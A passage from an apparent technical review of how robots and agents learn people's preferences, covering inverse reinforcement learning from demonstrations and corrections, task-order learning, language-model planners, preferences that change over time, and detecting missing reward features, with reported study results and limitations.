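Three features describe the path: its height above the table, its distance from an obstacle, and the side on which it passes the obstacle. Speed needs several features because a single weight could only favour going faster or slower. Avaei and colleagues cover the range of speeds with nine overlapping bell-shaped functions, so the learned reward can peak at a medium speed. The robot has separate speed weights for stretches near the obstacle and stretches further away, so it can learn that someone wants it to slow down when passing.

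A person teaches the robot by guiding its arm by hand through the whole task. The robot then updates its weights with the rule that Losey and colleagues use for pushes, using the demonstration in place of the corrected trajectory. To plan a movement, it first searches for the best path among smooth curves through one adjustable middle point, so it has to choose only three coordinates. It then keeps that path and adjusts the timing. Terms with fixed weights favour short paths, a safe default speed and staying clear of obstacles.

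Fourteen people taught a seven-joint arm to carry tomatoes past an obstacle. They chose their own preferences, whereas participants in the studies of pushes had been told what to want. Each gave one demonstration for the path and another for the speed, and could add path demonstrations until satisfied. Most were satisfied after the first, even when the robot applied the weights it had learned to two new arrangements of the scene. One participant with a strict idea of the right height needed three rounds. On average, participants spent 16.5 seconds guiding the arm.

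The evidence about speed is weaker. Optimising the timing could take three minutes, so the study used a simpler rule that picked out the main speed in the demonstration, and participants could not correct that speed afterwards. The study also did not compare the method with any other, so the high ratings show that people liked the result, but not that they would have liked another method's result less.

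In a second experiment, every participant had to express the same three path preferences: passing on the robot's side of the obstacle, staying far from it and staying high. In the three scenes, the learned path differed from the participant's own demonstrations by 14%, 20% and 17% of the distance from start to goal. Decoy paths that met only two of the preferences differed by 23% to 39%, and participants rated them lower.

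Avaei and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier version of Losey and colleagues' method. They gave both the same demonstration, in which the arm slowed down near an obstacle. In nine rearranged scenes, only Avaei and colleagues' method, which has separate weights for speed, slowed the arm near the obstacle. The earlier method spaces the points of its path evenly, so it cannot represent a change of speed. However, it can learn while the arm is moving, whereas Avaei and colleagues' method needs a full demonstration after each attempt.

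Their method also doesn't strictly separate preferences from requirements. A strong preference for staying close to an object can outweigh the collision term and produce a path that briefly hits the object. Increasing the weight of the collision term helps only up to a point, after which the term starts to override the person's preferences.

### Learning which step comes next

In *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation*, Van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger (2024) instead give the robot a set of motions and have it learn which one a person wants next. They distinguish the person's intention (where the object should end up) from the person's preference (how it should get there).

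In their experiment, a person and a robot arm carry a clothes hanger together between three hanging points. Two are on a rail, and the third is a lower peg that faces another way. To get from the rail to the peg, the pair has to move the hanger sideways, lower it and turn it, and people prefer to do these in different orders. The state records the hanger's position and orientation and who is holding it. There are 24 states, each with two to six possible actions.

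The robot infers where the hanger is going by keeping a probability for each destination and updating it after every step the person takes. Once the hanger is in place, the destination is known, and the robot makes one maximum entropy IRL update to its estimate of the person's reward for that destination. It then uses the new reward to predict what the person would do next in each state, and plans its own actions to fit those predictions.

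The robot has its own reward. It loses 1 for an action that the person resists or that changes nothing, and 0.33 for staying passive when it could have helped. If we look only one step ahead, an action that is right with probability p loses 1 − p on average, so acting is better than waiting only if p is above 0.67. When two destinations are equally likely and require different actions, the robot waits for the person to lead. It hesitated less in simulations where the penalty for waiting was 0.5.

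Twenty-four people aged 19 to 77 each chose an order of steps and moved the hanger nine times with this learning robot and nine times with an imitator. The imitator repeated whatever the person had last done in the same state after leaving the same hanging point. The imitator chose more correct actions than the learning robot only in the one trip that exactly repeated an earlier one. In the other trips, the learning robot did at least as well and often much better. Participants said the learning robot made the task easier (p = 0.006), supported their intentions better (p = 0.007) and understood their preferences better (p = 0.035). The researchers ran one-sided tests on twelve such statements, so the last of these results could be chance.

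The learning robot did not reduce physical effort. People generally exerted more force when the robot was more active, whether or not it had chosen the right action. Van der Spaa and colleagues think this was largely because the robot moved in straight lines between fixed points, which people found unnatural. Several people also seemed to want it to move faster. A robot can thus choose the right action and still be tiring to work with because of how it moves. The researchers expect that learning path and speed, as Avaei and colleagues do, would help, but they did not test the combination.

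### Preferences as constraints on a plan

A kitchen has far more states than the hanger task, so IRL needs a lot of computation there. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) instead expresses preferences in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. The goal of the task, such as a fully laid table, is a hard constraint, so no learned preference can make the planner leave it unmet. A preference is a soft constraint, a condition that the user would like the plan to meet but will give up if meeting it takes too much effort or conflicts with something else.

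In one system, a simulated robot lays a table in a flat. It has to learn whether the user wants cupboards and drawers left open or closed, how many of them it should operate, and in what order it should do the parts of the task. The user compares ten pairs of plans, and a neural network uses the answers to predict each of the three preferences.

An answer often has several possible explanations. Suppose one plan has the robot close the cupboards and serve snacks before laying out the dishes, and the other has it leave the cupboards open and start with the dishes. A user who picks the first plan may care about the cupboards, the order or both. Narcomey and colleagues therefore also trained networks to predict how likely each preference is, instead of naming a single one. The table compares how often one such network and a baseline identified all three preferences correctly. The baseline picked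 at random among the preferences that fitted all ten answers.

| Errors in the simulated user's answers | Network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 90% |
| Few (β = 10) | 65% | 53% |
| Many (β = 1) | 22% | 7% |

The network is much more robust to users' mistakes than the baseline, but it is still wrong nearly four times in five at the noise level in the last row, which Narcomey and colleagues call typical. All the users were simulated, with errors that follow the noisily rational model.

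The method also treats the three preferences as equally important. If all the cupboards are open at the start, a user who wants them closed but also wants the robot to operate as few of them as possible cannot have both. The planner then needs the relative importance of the two preferences, which the ten comparisons do not provide.

Robots can learn what order people prefer from observation as well as from questions. *PARAssist* (2026) describes an earlier system in which a robot learned people's preferred sequences of subtasks by watching them do their share of a joint task, such as making pizza.

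### Chores with no fixed list of preferences

Narcomey and colleagues decided in advance which three kinds of preference the robot would look for. Such a list is hard to write for loading a dishwasher, where one person may sort by material and another by size. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) gives each object-place pair its own weight. The person picks an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person moves it if the place is wrong.

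If the robot puts a mug on the top shelf and the person moves it to the bottom one, the weight for "mug, bottom shelf" goes up by the learning rate and the weight for "mug, top shelf" goes down by the same amount. This is the same update as for pushes, applied to placements instead of trajectories. But 25 objects and 25 places require 625 weights, and an owner would have to make many corrections to set them all. Newman and colleagues therefore trained a large neural network on 1,000 simulated people. The network takes the current person's recent actions as input and outputs a full set of starting weights, which corrections then adjust.

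Before any such adjustment, the robot placed 77% of objects correctly with five objects and five places, 67% with ten of each and 41% with 25 of each. Simpler linear models reached at most 30% at the largest size. One correction takes about 1,250 arithmetic operations at that size, compared with about 400 million for updating the large network, so the robot doesn't have to pause to compute it. But the simulated people chose placements using weights of exactly the form the robot was estimating, and real owners may not choose that way.

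Moving a blue mug to correct the robot changes only the two weights for that mug, so the robot learns nothing about other blue mugs. In thesis experiments, Newman compared weights for individual objects with weights for qualities of objects. When simulated preferences depended on such qualities, what the robot learned about the qualities also helped it with new objects, while weights for individual objects did not. Weights for individual objects worked better when preferences did not depend on the qualities.

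*DegustaBot* (2024), also part of the thesis, uses a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text. The model is shown how a person has set tables before and in what order they placed the objects. It then chooses objects for a new table and decides where they go and in what order. In tests on real people's arrangements, its tables were acceptable, though the task remained difficult. Because it produces an arrangement instead of weights, it doesn't show how much the person would mind a different one.

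### Splitting a demonstration into subtasks

Hierarchical IRL tries to infer preferences at more than one level from the same demonstrations. According to *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025), a single reward function may be unable to describe a complex task, so these methods divide each demonstration into segments and solve an IRL problem for each one. An early version by Michini and How (2012) gives each segment a simple reward for reaching a subgoal and does not need the number of subgoals to be specified in advance.

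*HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) identifies subgoals from changes in the motion. Over a short stretch, the next state is roughly a fixed linear function of the current one. When that function changes, for example because the hand touches an object, the algorithm marks a transition. It then groups transitions that occur at similar places and times in several demonstrations, and treats each group as a subgoal.

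Next, the algorithm adds a progress list v to the state, with one entry per subgoal. An entry changes from 0 to 1 when the robot reaches that subgoal, but only if it has already reached the previous one. The reward becomes

R(s, v) = w · φ(s) + u · v

where φ(s) lists the ordinary features and u holds the weights for progress. Maximum entropy IRL estimates w and u together. The progress list lets the robot act differently in the same place at different stages of the task, while the features that matter throughout keep their weights.

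Krishnan and colleagues tested this on simulated parallel parking with five demonstrations. The algorithm found two intermediate subgoals, positioning the car and lining it up before reversing. After 1,250 practice attempts, a car trained on the resulting reward parked successfully 93% of the time, compared with 60% for one trained with ordinary IRL. When the researchers hid the car's speed from it, the success rates after 2,000 attempts were 86% and under 10%, because the progress list replaced some of the missing information. But in a maze with a single route, ordinary IRL already revealed the route, and adding subgoals made learning 60% slower.

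A person can also mark the subgoals, which are states the robot must pass through, such as the doorway between two rooms. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Shen, 2018), the person marks these and gives one or two full demonstrations. The robot then attempts each part of the task. If it takes more than a set number of steps beyond the minimum (5 extra steps for easy tasks, 20 for hard ones), the person demonstrates only that part. The robot also learns from its failed attempts by moving its reward away from the states it visited in them.

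The robot generally needed fewer demonstrated steps with this method than with full demonstrations, both on grids of up to 32 by 32 cells and in a parking task with about 5,000 states. Randomly chosen subgoals worked on the smallest grid but not on the 16-by-16 one, so it matters where the person puts them. People marked the subgoals in these tests, but a shortest-path algorithm produced the demonstrations, so the savings were not measured with the imperfect demonstrations that a real teacher would give.

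*GORDON* (2026) trains one reward model on whole demonstrations, uses changes in this reward over time to locate the stages of the task, and then trains a separate reward and policy for each stage. It needed 25 demonstrations for each of its three-dimensional tasks and 100 for a simpler two-dimensional one. The stages it found closely matched the real ones.

These methods are better at finding the structure of a task than a person's preferences about it. Pan and Shen define subgoals as the states that all routes from start to goal share, but a preference such as "glasses before plates" is a choice among routes that all clear the table. Krishnan and colleagues assume the subgoals come in one fixed order. If an owner happened to take the glasses first in all five demonstrations, their algorithm would treat that order as part of the task, even if the owner didn't care about it.

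### Why the levels are hard to join

Suppose the robot is carrying a plate to the dishwasher and the owner pushes its arm to the left. The owner may want it to scrape the plate into the waste bin on the left first, or to keep farther from a guest's laptop on the right. If the push is equally likely under either wish, it isn't evidence for one over the other. A robot that learns only about motion cannot consider the bin, so it will increase its weight on distance from the laptop and keep heading for the dishwasher.

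Something similar happened in the hanger experiment. On one trip, the straight line to the next point was physically awkward to follow, and people went through another point first in every recorded case. The robot treated this as a preference about the order of steps and partly unlearned the preference it had correctly inferred. Van der Spaa and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by updating the reward only when the destination is known, but a robot that must respond to a push immediately cannot wait that long.

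Splitting demonstrations into segments creates another problem, because an error in one cut affects both levels. For example, the owner might guide the arm to the dishwasher at 0.2 metres per second holding a glass, and back at 0.6 metres per second empty. The recording has 30 evenly timed points on the way there and 10 on the way back. If the algorithm makes the cut five points too late, the average speed in the carrying segment becomes about 0.26 metres per second, so the robot learns to carry glasses too fast. The segment also ends in mid-air halfway back to the table, so the robot learns the wrong subgoal. More demonstrations will not help if the algorithm makes the same error in each.

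The algorithm from Krishnan and colleagues splits a task into subtasks where the motion changes character. A person who always slows down near a laptop also changes the motion at about the same place each time, so the algorithm could mistake a preference about speed for the start of a new subtask.

Preferences about order are also difficult to capture because the current state may not show what has already happened. An owner may want the robot to wipe the table once, after clearing it. If the state records only where the items are and what the hand holds, it is the same before and after wiping. A reward that depends only on this state must give wiping the same value both times, so the robot either never wipes the table or never stops. Krishnan and colleagues showed this effect in a grid where the robot had to visit one goal before another on the far side of a narrow passage. The correct direction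 in the passage depended on whether the robot had already reached the first goal, and it could not learn the task without a record of its progress.

Adding such a record makes the planning problem larger. With a yes-or-no entry for each of the six items and one for wiping, there are 128 possible records if the steps can happen in any order, and each can occur with any arm position. A fixed order reduces the number to eight, but then the robot cannot represent an owner who has no fixed order. Narcomey and colleagues' soft constraints avoid part of this difficulty because they can apply to the whole plan, so a planner can check directly whether wiping comes last. However, someone still has to include wiping among the events that a constraint can cover.

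### Language models above the motion level

Several recent systems use large language models to learn task-level preferences, because these models already contain a good deal of knowledge about chores and owners can tell them a preference in ordinary words. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a language model infers a preference from a record of what someone did, writes it down, and then plans a sequence of actions from that description. The researchers also test the planner with the correct preference, and with the record alone. Comparing the three versions shows whether a bad plan comes from a wrong inference or from poor planning, which is harder to tell when a single network does both.

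*ADAPT* (2025) trains a language model to ask about preferences while it carries out a task. A second model, the teacher, has access to the user's preferences and chooses the next action. When the two models choose different actions, the first may be missing information, so the training method looks for a question that would have supplied it. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, for example, a useful question would be which toppings the user likes. The model tends to produce questions even when no information is missing, and some have little to do with the preference. Another language model simulates the user during these tasks.

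A plan that sounds reasonable may still be impossible for a robot arm to carry out. *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of putting an open box in a cupboard. Laying the box on its side may spill the contents, while standing it upright can put it out of the robot's reach. In that system, the language model proposes the steps and how to carry out each one, and the robot learns the motions by trial and error. The robot learns which proposals work, but not which of those a particular owner prefers.

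Two systems combine preferences with physical limits. APRICOT, described in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), asks the user about unclear preferences and adapts its plan to the available space. The system in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025) learns household preferences on the spot and applies them within the task's physical constraints.

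Language models can also adjust how a robot moves. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) is for people with paralysis, who may be unable to guide or push a robot arm. The person watches the robot do a task with its default settings and then comments in their own words. A language model converts the comments into rules for the robot's behaviour, using the person's clinical background, a list of the task's phases and the available settings, such as low, medium or high speed. This connects motion preferences to steps of the task, but only through settings that a designer has provided. *OVITA* (2025) uses a language model to adapt the trajectory itself to the user's request.

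*TacStyle* (2026) allows finer adjustments. The robot first learns a compact range of motion styles, for instance from gentle to firm wiping. When someone asks it to wipe firmly, a language model chooses a value in that range and passes it to the motion policy. If the person then asks for slightly more pressure, the language model can move the value a little further. *TacStyle* needed fewer labelled examples than recent models that link language directly to actions, and it produced the requested behaviour more precisely.

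In all these systems, the part that moves the arm comes from a designer or from earlier training. None of them infers a motion reward from the owner's pushes or demonstrations while a language model learns the same owner's task preferences. If one did, the push to the left would again be ambiguous, because the robot would have to decide whether to treat it as evidence for the language model or for the motion reward. The robot could tell which if the owner said "scrape it first" while pushing, but not if the owner pushed without speaking.

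## Preferences that hold across tasks or change over time

Woodworth calls a preference local if it concerns how to do one well-defined task, such as wanting the glasses cleared before the plates. A preference is global if it belongs to the person and applies in any task, such as disliking reminders while reading. A global preference can concern motion, such as moving slowly near people, or the choice of steps, such as never leaving a hot stove unattended.

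Woodworth and colleagues describe two simple ways to apply IRL to several tasks. The robot can infer a separate reward for each task, but then nothing it learns from one task helps with the next. Or it can infer a single reward that explains everything the person does, but that reward would be very complex and need a huge number of demonstrations.

### A known task and an unknown person

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward weights into two parts:

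weights in task t = θ + Rₜ

The robot knows the weights that define the task, Rₜ, but not the personal weights, θ, which are the same in every task. When a self-driving car parks, for example, Rₜ rewards it for getting into the space, and θ includes a weight on courtesy that would stop it from boxing in the neighbouring cars.

The robot proposes a plan for each task. If the plan is worth almost as much to the person as their own best plan (a difference of less than ε), they accept it. Otherwise the plan counts as a surprise, and the person demonstrates what they would have done.

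To learn from surprises, the robot keeps track of the region of personal weights that are still possible, and plans as though the centre of that region, c, were correct. After a surprise, it knows that its own plan scored at least as well as the person's under c, but that the person's plan scores better by more than ε under θ. Subtracting one inequality from the other cancels the task weights and leaves

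(θ − c) · (Φ(person) − Φ(robot)) > ε

The true weights therefore lie on one side of a cut through the centre, and the robot can discard the other half. It then fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining half and uses the centre of that ellipsoid as its next guess. Each cut shrinks the region by at least a fixed proportion, but no cut removes the weights very close to the true ones. The surprises must therefore stop eventually:

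number of surprises ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

Here d is the number of personal weights, each between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of a plan's features add up to at most 1. With an ε of 0.1, the limit is 175 surprises for four weights and over 4,300 for 20. These limits hold even if an adversary chooses the tasks, so an ordinary household may produce far fewer surprises. But Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of surprises is at least proportional to d log(1/ε) for any algorithm. Their results are theorems, which they did not test on people or robots.

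### Why few surprises do not reveal the reward

A robot can stop surprising its owner without knowing what the owner wants. If the owner asks it to carry the same object across the same table every day, it can copy the first demonstration and cause no more surprises while the task stays the same, even though infinitely many personal reward functions are consistent with that path. The next surprise may come years later, when a laptop first appears on the table. The bound limits the number of surprises, but not when they happen or how bad they are.

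Amin and colleagues show that if the robot's behavior could no longer surprise the person on any possible task, its weights would be within ε of the true ones. But a robot that does not choose its tasks cannot deliberately reach that point.

If the robot can choose the tasks, it can find the personal reward by binary search. In each task, the person can either stay in a state, where the robot has added a known task reward, or leave for a reference state whose reward is zero. Their choice shows whether their personal reward for the first state, plus the added amount, is above or below zero. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so seven tasks can locate a value between −1 and 1 to within 0.01. One task can test all the states at once, so a larger problem needs no more tasks. However, the person has to show what they would do from every state and treat the artificial reward exactly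 like a real one.

Woodworth points out that the missing information does no harm if the robot only has to perform tasks, because it can fail to tell two rewards apart only if the difference has hardly mattered in any task so far. But a therapist may want to use the weights themselves as evidence about a patient's health, in which case the robot could suggest informative tasks.

### Learning only by watching

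Repeated IRL would require someone receiving occupational therapy to watch the robot closely, notice each action more than ε worse than the best one, return to the same situation and demonstrate the best way to continue. Woodworth considers this unrealistic, and adds that the robot may be physically unable to do what the person demonstrates. The method also treats the task's importance to the user as known, although people differ in how motivated they are to finish an exercise.

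In observational repeated IRL, which Woodworth and colleagues developed to avoid these demands, the user simply does various tasks while the robot watches. The weights become

weights in task i = θ + kᵢRᵢ

where kᵢ is the user's unknown motivation for task i. Suppose a therapist recommends neck exercises, which gives them a task reward of 1, but the user does back exercises instead. A robot that assumed k = 1 would have to conclude that the user's personal reward for back exercises is above 1. If k is really 0.2, a personal reward of 0.5 is enough to explain the choice.

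The algorithm extends maximum margin IRL and infers θ and all the motivations together by minimising

‖θ‖² + B‖k − 1‖² + C(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

As in ordinary maximum margin IRL, the first term keeps the personal weights small, and the third penalises behaviour that falls short of the required margin, with one ξ for each task. The second term is new and keeps each motivation close to 1, because people usually want to complete their tasks. The constants B and C set how much the second and third terms count.

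The robot needs to see several tasks to separate θ from k. If a user does neck exercises when the therapist recommends them, they may like neck exercises or they may be following the advice. With data from only that task, the penalties determine how much of the behavior the algorithm attributes to θ and how much to k. Observing what the same user does when the therapist recommends wrist exercises provides evidence for telling the two explanations apart.

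Woodworth and colleagues tested the algorithm on prehabilitation, here meaning exercises that help prevent repetitive strain injuries. Four people aged 20 to 24 did about two ten-minute sessions a day for five days. A Double robot, a screen on a wheeled stand, showed them one of six sets of advice from a physical therapist. They then chose freely from 16 exercises, a standing and a non-standing version for each of eight body parts. The algorithm received the body part, duration and version of every exercise they chose.

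The participants' true weights are unknown, so the researchers tested whether the algorithm could learn from a user's first n sessions and predict the exercise times in the next one. The error fell as n grew, with diminishing returns. The algorithm also inferred that one user preferred to stand and liked back exercises. Its estimate of the personal weights changed little after the sixth round of computation, but this doesn't show that the estimate was correct.

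This is weak evidence that the method finds global preferences. All the tasks used the same menu of exercises with different advice, so the study did not test whether anything learned during therapy helps in the kitchen. It compared the predictions with those of a random policy, but not with a simple rule such as predicting the average of the earlier sessions. The robot also ended each session once the exercise time passed ten minutes, which probably made the times easier to predict. The study used a physical robot, which gave instructions and structured the sessions but did not adapt its behaviour to the inferred preferences.

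To transfer preferences between tasks that differ more, the robot needs features that mean the same thing in both. *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (2021) uses the movement and the physical and mental effort that each assembly step requires. The researchers had real users demonstrate a short practice assembly, learned each user's feature weights by maximum entropy IRL, and used the same weights to predict that user's actions in the actual assembly. The method assumes that someone who leaves tiring steps until last in one assembly will do so in the other.

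### When preferences change

All the methods above treat the personal weights as fixed, so old evidence counts as much as new. Maximum entropy IRL, for example, fits the weights to reproduce the average features of all the demonstrations. If an owner keeps a mug 10 cm from the laptop in 20 demonstrations and then, after a spill, keeps it 30 cm away in the next five, the average is 14 cm, a distance the owner has never chosen.

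A forgetting factor gives older evidence less weight. With a factor of 0.9, the latest demonstration has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. In this invented example, the robot adapts much faster than it would without the factor.

| Demonstrations since the change | Average with equal weights | Average with a forgetting factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0 cm | 18.8 cm |
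| 10 | 16.7 cm | 23.6 cm |
| 20 | 20.0 cm | 27.8 cm |

The disadvantage is that the estimate stays noisy however long the robot watches. The weights on the demonstrations never add up to more than ten, so random errors never average out completely. The robot also forgets preferences that have not changed. If its evidence fades with time, an owner who has guests once a year may have to teach it how to behave around them every year.

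The Kalman filter that Losey and O'Malley apply to corrections has a similar effect, because it models the weights as drifting. In the earlier example with one weight, K falls towards zero without drift, but settles at about 0.095 if the weight drifts with a variance of 0.01 between corrections. New corrections then have about as much influence as with a forgetting factor of 0.9.

Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, analyse forgetting in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the machine observes its rewards. Over K attempts with a total amount of change Δ, their algorithm's regret grows at most in proportion to Δ^(1/4)K^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. If Δ stays the same, the bound on the average regret per attempt halves when K increases sixteenfold. If preferences keep changing at a steady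 rate, Δ grows with K and the bound on the average does not shrink. A robot that infers rewards from behaviour has less information than this algorithm.

Another option is to start exploring again after a person's preferences change. In *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (2018), an agent learns which information a person finds interesting by sometimes telling them something at random and receiving a score. If the person's interests change, the agent can go back to giving random information more often, but somebody or something has to detect the change first.

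An explicit model of change can predict when preferences will switch. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) assumes that a person is always in one of several preference modes, each with its own reward function, and that the behaviour of others can move them between modes. For instance, a passenger might want a self-driving car to keep a greater distance after another driver cuts in. Unlike a robot that forgets, a robot with such a model can return to the earlier preferences when the passenger relaxes. But it has to learn several reward functions and what triggers the switches between them.

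A user's behaviour can change for reasons other than preference. Woodworth gives the example of a user who avoids lifting their left arm above the shoulder, possibly because of an injury. The robot can respond to an injury in much the same way as to a preference, but the therapist needs to know which it is. Woodworth suggests that the robot explain why the movement matters and ask the user to try it. If the user still doesn't do it, they are probably unable to.

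### People who are still finding out what they like

Sometimes a person's preference stays the same, but they are still discovering it. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards they don't know. In each round of their version, the person asks for an option, the robot chooses which one to carry out, and the person experiences the result. The robot sees the requests but not how much the person enjoyed each result.

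If a person knows what they want and only makes random mistakes, the robot can carry out their most frequent request. If the person is still learning what they like, this rule can fail permanently. For example, someone might try a new way of organising their desk on a bad day, dislike it and ask for the old one from then on. The robot would conclude from these requests that the old arrangement is better and never bring back the new one, even if the new one would have suited the person better. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen with a person who always asks for whatever has worked best so far. The robot can prevent it by trying every option from time to time, but less and less often.

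They also trained robot policies to help simulated people choose among four options over 50 rounds, with a reward of 0 or 1 in each round. The table shows how much the robot's help raised or lowered the total reward.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the correct model of the person | Robot assumes the person already knows their preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
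| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed that the person already knew their preferences, its help was harmful in four of the five cases. The simulated people who benefited most from a correct model repeated a choice after it succeeded and switched after it failed. This is a poor strategy for someone learning alone, but it lets the robot infer exactly how each round went. With the robot's help, these people did almost as well as the best unaided learner.

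These gains are not guaranteed when the robot doesn't know how a person learns. A policy trained for the first kind of learner in the table also helped the next three, but several other mismatches between the policy and the learner did harm. Chan and colleagues did not test real people or a physical robot, and the bandit does not model how each choice changes the situation for the next one.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports that people who are still learning can reveal more about their preferences than people whose behaviour is settled. For example, an expert who always picks the best of three desk arrangements doesn't reveal how the other two compare, but someone who tries all three, drops one immediately and gives up another only after a week provides some evidence of this.

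How much a robot can infer depends on how the person learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) first assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero. The robot can then do nearly as well as the person by predicting that their latest choice is the best one. But it generally cannot learn how much they like the alternatives, because someone who always chooses the same option may love it or may like all the options equally. The robot therefore has little information for predicting what the person would prefer when the situation changes.

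They prove a stronger result for people whose choices become noisily rational as they learn. If p(a) is the share of past choices that went to option a, the robot can estimate

R(a) = (1/β) × (log p(a) − average of log p over all options)

up to an added constant. The average error shrinks over time because the early experiments make up a smaller and smaller share of the choices. The robot needs to have seen every option at least once, and the guarantee is weaker for options that people rarely choose. It also depends on the person settling down. If their tastes kept changing, the shares would mix old and new preferences, as the average distance from the laptop did above.

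### A written memory that the agent can revise

Software agents can store preferences as text. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a separate memory of short notes about each user. When a request is unclear and the notes don't help, the agent asks a question before acting and saves the answer. When the user corrects a mistake, the agent looks for a similar note to rewrite, and adds a new one if none is similar enough.

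In one of their examples, the agent learns that Kate likes Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy. She explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, so the agent adds this condition to its memory. Later it brings tea again, but by then she prefers coffee. The agent had no reason to doubt its note, so it would not have asked her first.

Liang and colleagues prove that if the agent has no other source of doubt, one correction after each change limits it to one mistake per change. An agent that only asks questions beforehand can keep making mistakes indefinitely. The proof assumes that a single correction fixes everything that changed, which is optimistic if a user's habits change in several ways at once.

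The researchers tested this on household requests, such as bringing an item or putting it in the right place, and on online shopping. A language model played the household users and answered shopping questions, while a fixed set of rules judged the purchases. The agents learned one set of preferences and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the users' preferences, let the agents learn again and tested them again. The table shows the success rates.

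| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household test after preferences changed, the agent that only asked questions did worse than an agent with no memory, because it relied on outdated notes and rarely asked. Corrections fixed most of this problem. Adding questions to corrections made almost no difference to that final result, but it prevented many mistakes while the agents were first learning.

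Although Liang and colleagues describe the household tasks as embodied manipulation, the agent worked from written lists of objects and places, with no physical robot. Its notes can record that Kate now prefers coffee, but they don't contain reward weights, so a robot arm couldn't use them to work out how much longer Kate would wait for her coffee if that kept it away from her laptop.

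## Teaching the robot which features of the scene matter

A correction can change the wrong weight if the robot lacks the feature the person cares about. Suppose a robot carrying a mug computes how close it is to the table and to the owner, but has no feature for the laptop. The owner pushes the mug sideways so that it won't pass over the laptop, and the push happens to bring it nearer to their chair. Closeness to the owner rises by 0.20 and closeness to the table falls by 0.05. With a learning rate of 1, the correction update raises the weight on closeness to the owner by 0.20. The robot now favors paths close to the owner, and it will still carry the mug over the laptop whenever its best path leads there.

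Keeping a probability for every candidate reward does not prevent this, because Bayes' theorem only compares the candidates with one another. If the push has a probability of 0.002 under one candidate and 0.0005 under the only other one, a robot that started with even odds becomes 80% sure of the first, although neither explains the push well.

### Noticing that no known feature fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that estimates how well any of its candidate rewards explains what the person did. Most methods fix β, which describes how reliably people choose, before learning starts. This robot infers β together with the reward weights. The overall size of the weights is fixed so that the robot can distinguish their effect from that of β. If some set of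 weights fits the behaviour with a high β, the person seems to be pursuing something the robot can represent. If every set of weights needs a β near zero, the behaviour looks random under all of the robot's candidate rewards, and the person may well care about something the robot doesn't measure.

For example, suppose the robot measures only the length of each of the three mug paths from the section on demonstrations and gives length a weight of −1.

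| β | Probability of A (shortest path) | Probability of C (long detour) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.002 |

If the owner demonstrates path A, a high β fits best. If they demonstrate path C to protect a laptop that the robot can't represent, a β close to zero fits best. With β that low, all paths are about equally likely under any weights, so the demonstration hardly changes the robot's estimate of the weights.

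Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a robot arm holding a cup from a cupboard shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own body, for which the robot had no feature, β was low for every set of weights.

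The result changed when the person was in a different position. Some of the demonstrations that kept the cup away from the person's body now also kept it away from the laptop, and from each of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. A missing feature therefore goes unnoticed when a known feature happens to vary with it. A robot with more features is more likely to have one that fits by accident, so it needs more varied evidence to detect that a feature is missing.

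The robot can also lose confidence when no feature is missing. Its table feature added up the cup's height above the table at every time step, so the best motion lowered the cup immediately and kept it at the table. People lowered the cup gradually, so the robot interpreted a single demonstration as erratic, though it learned the right weights from all 12 demonstrations together. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from a low β whether a feature is missing or the model of how people behave is wrong.

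Pushes require a faster calculation, because the robot has to respond while it is moving. It compares the person's push, u, with the smallest push, u\*, that would have changed the known features by the same amounts:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

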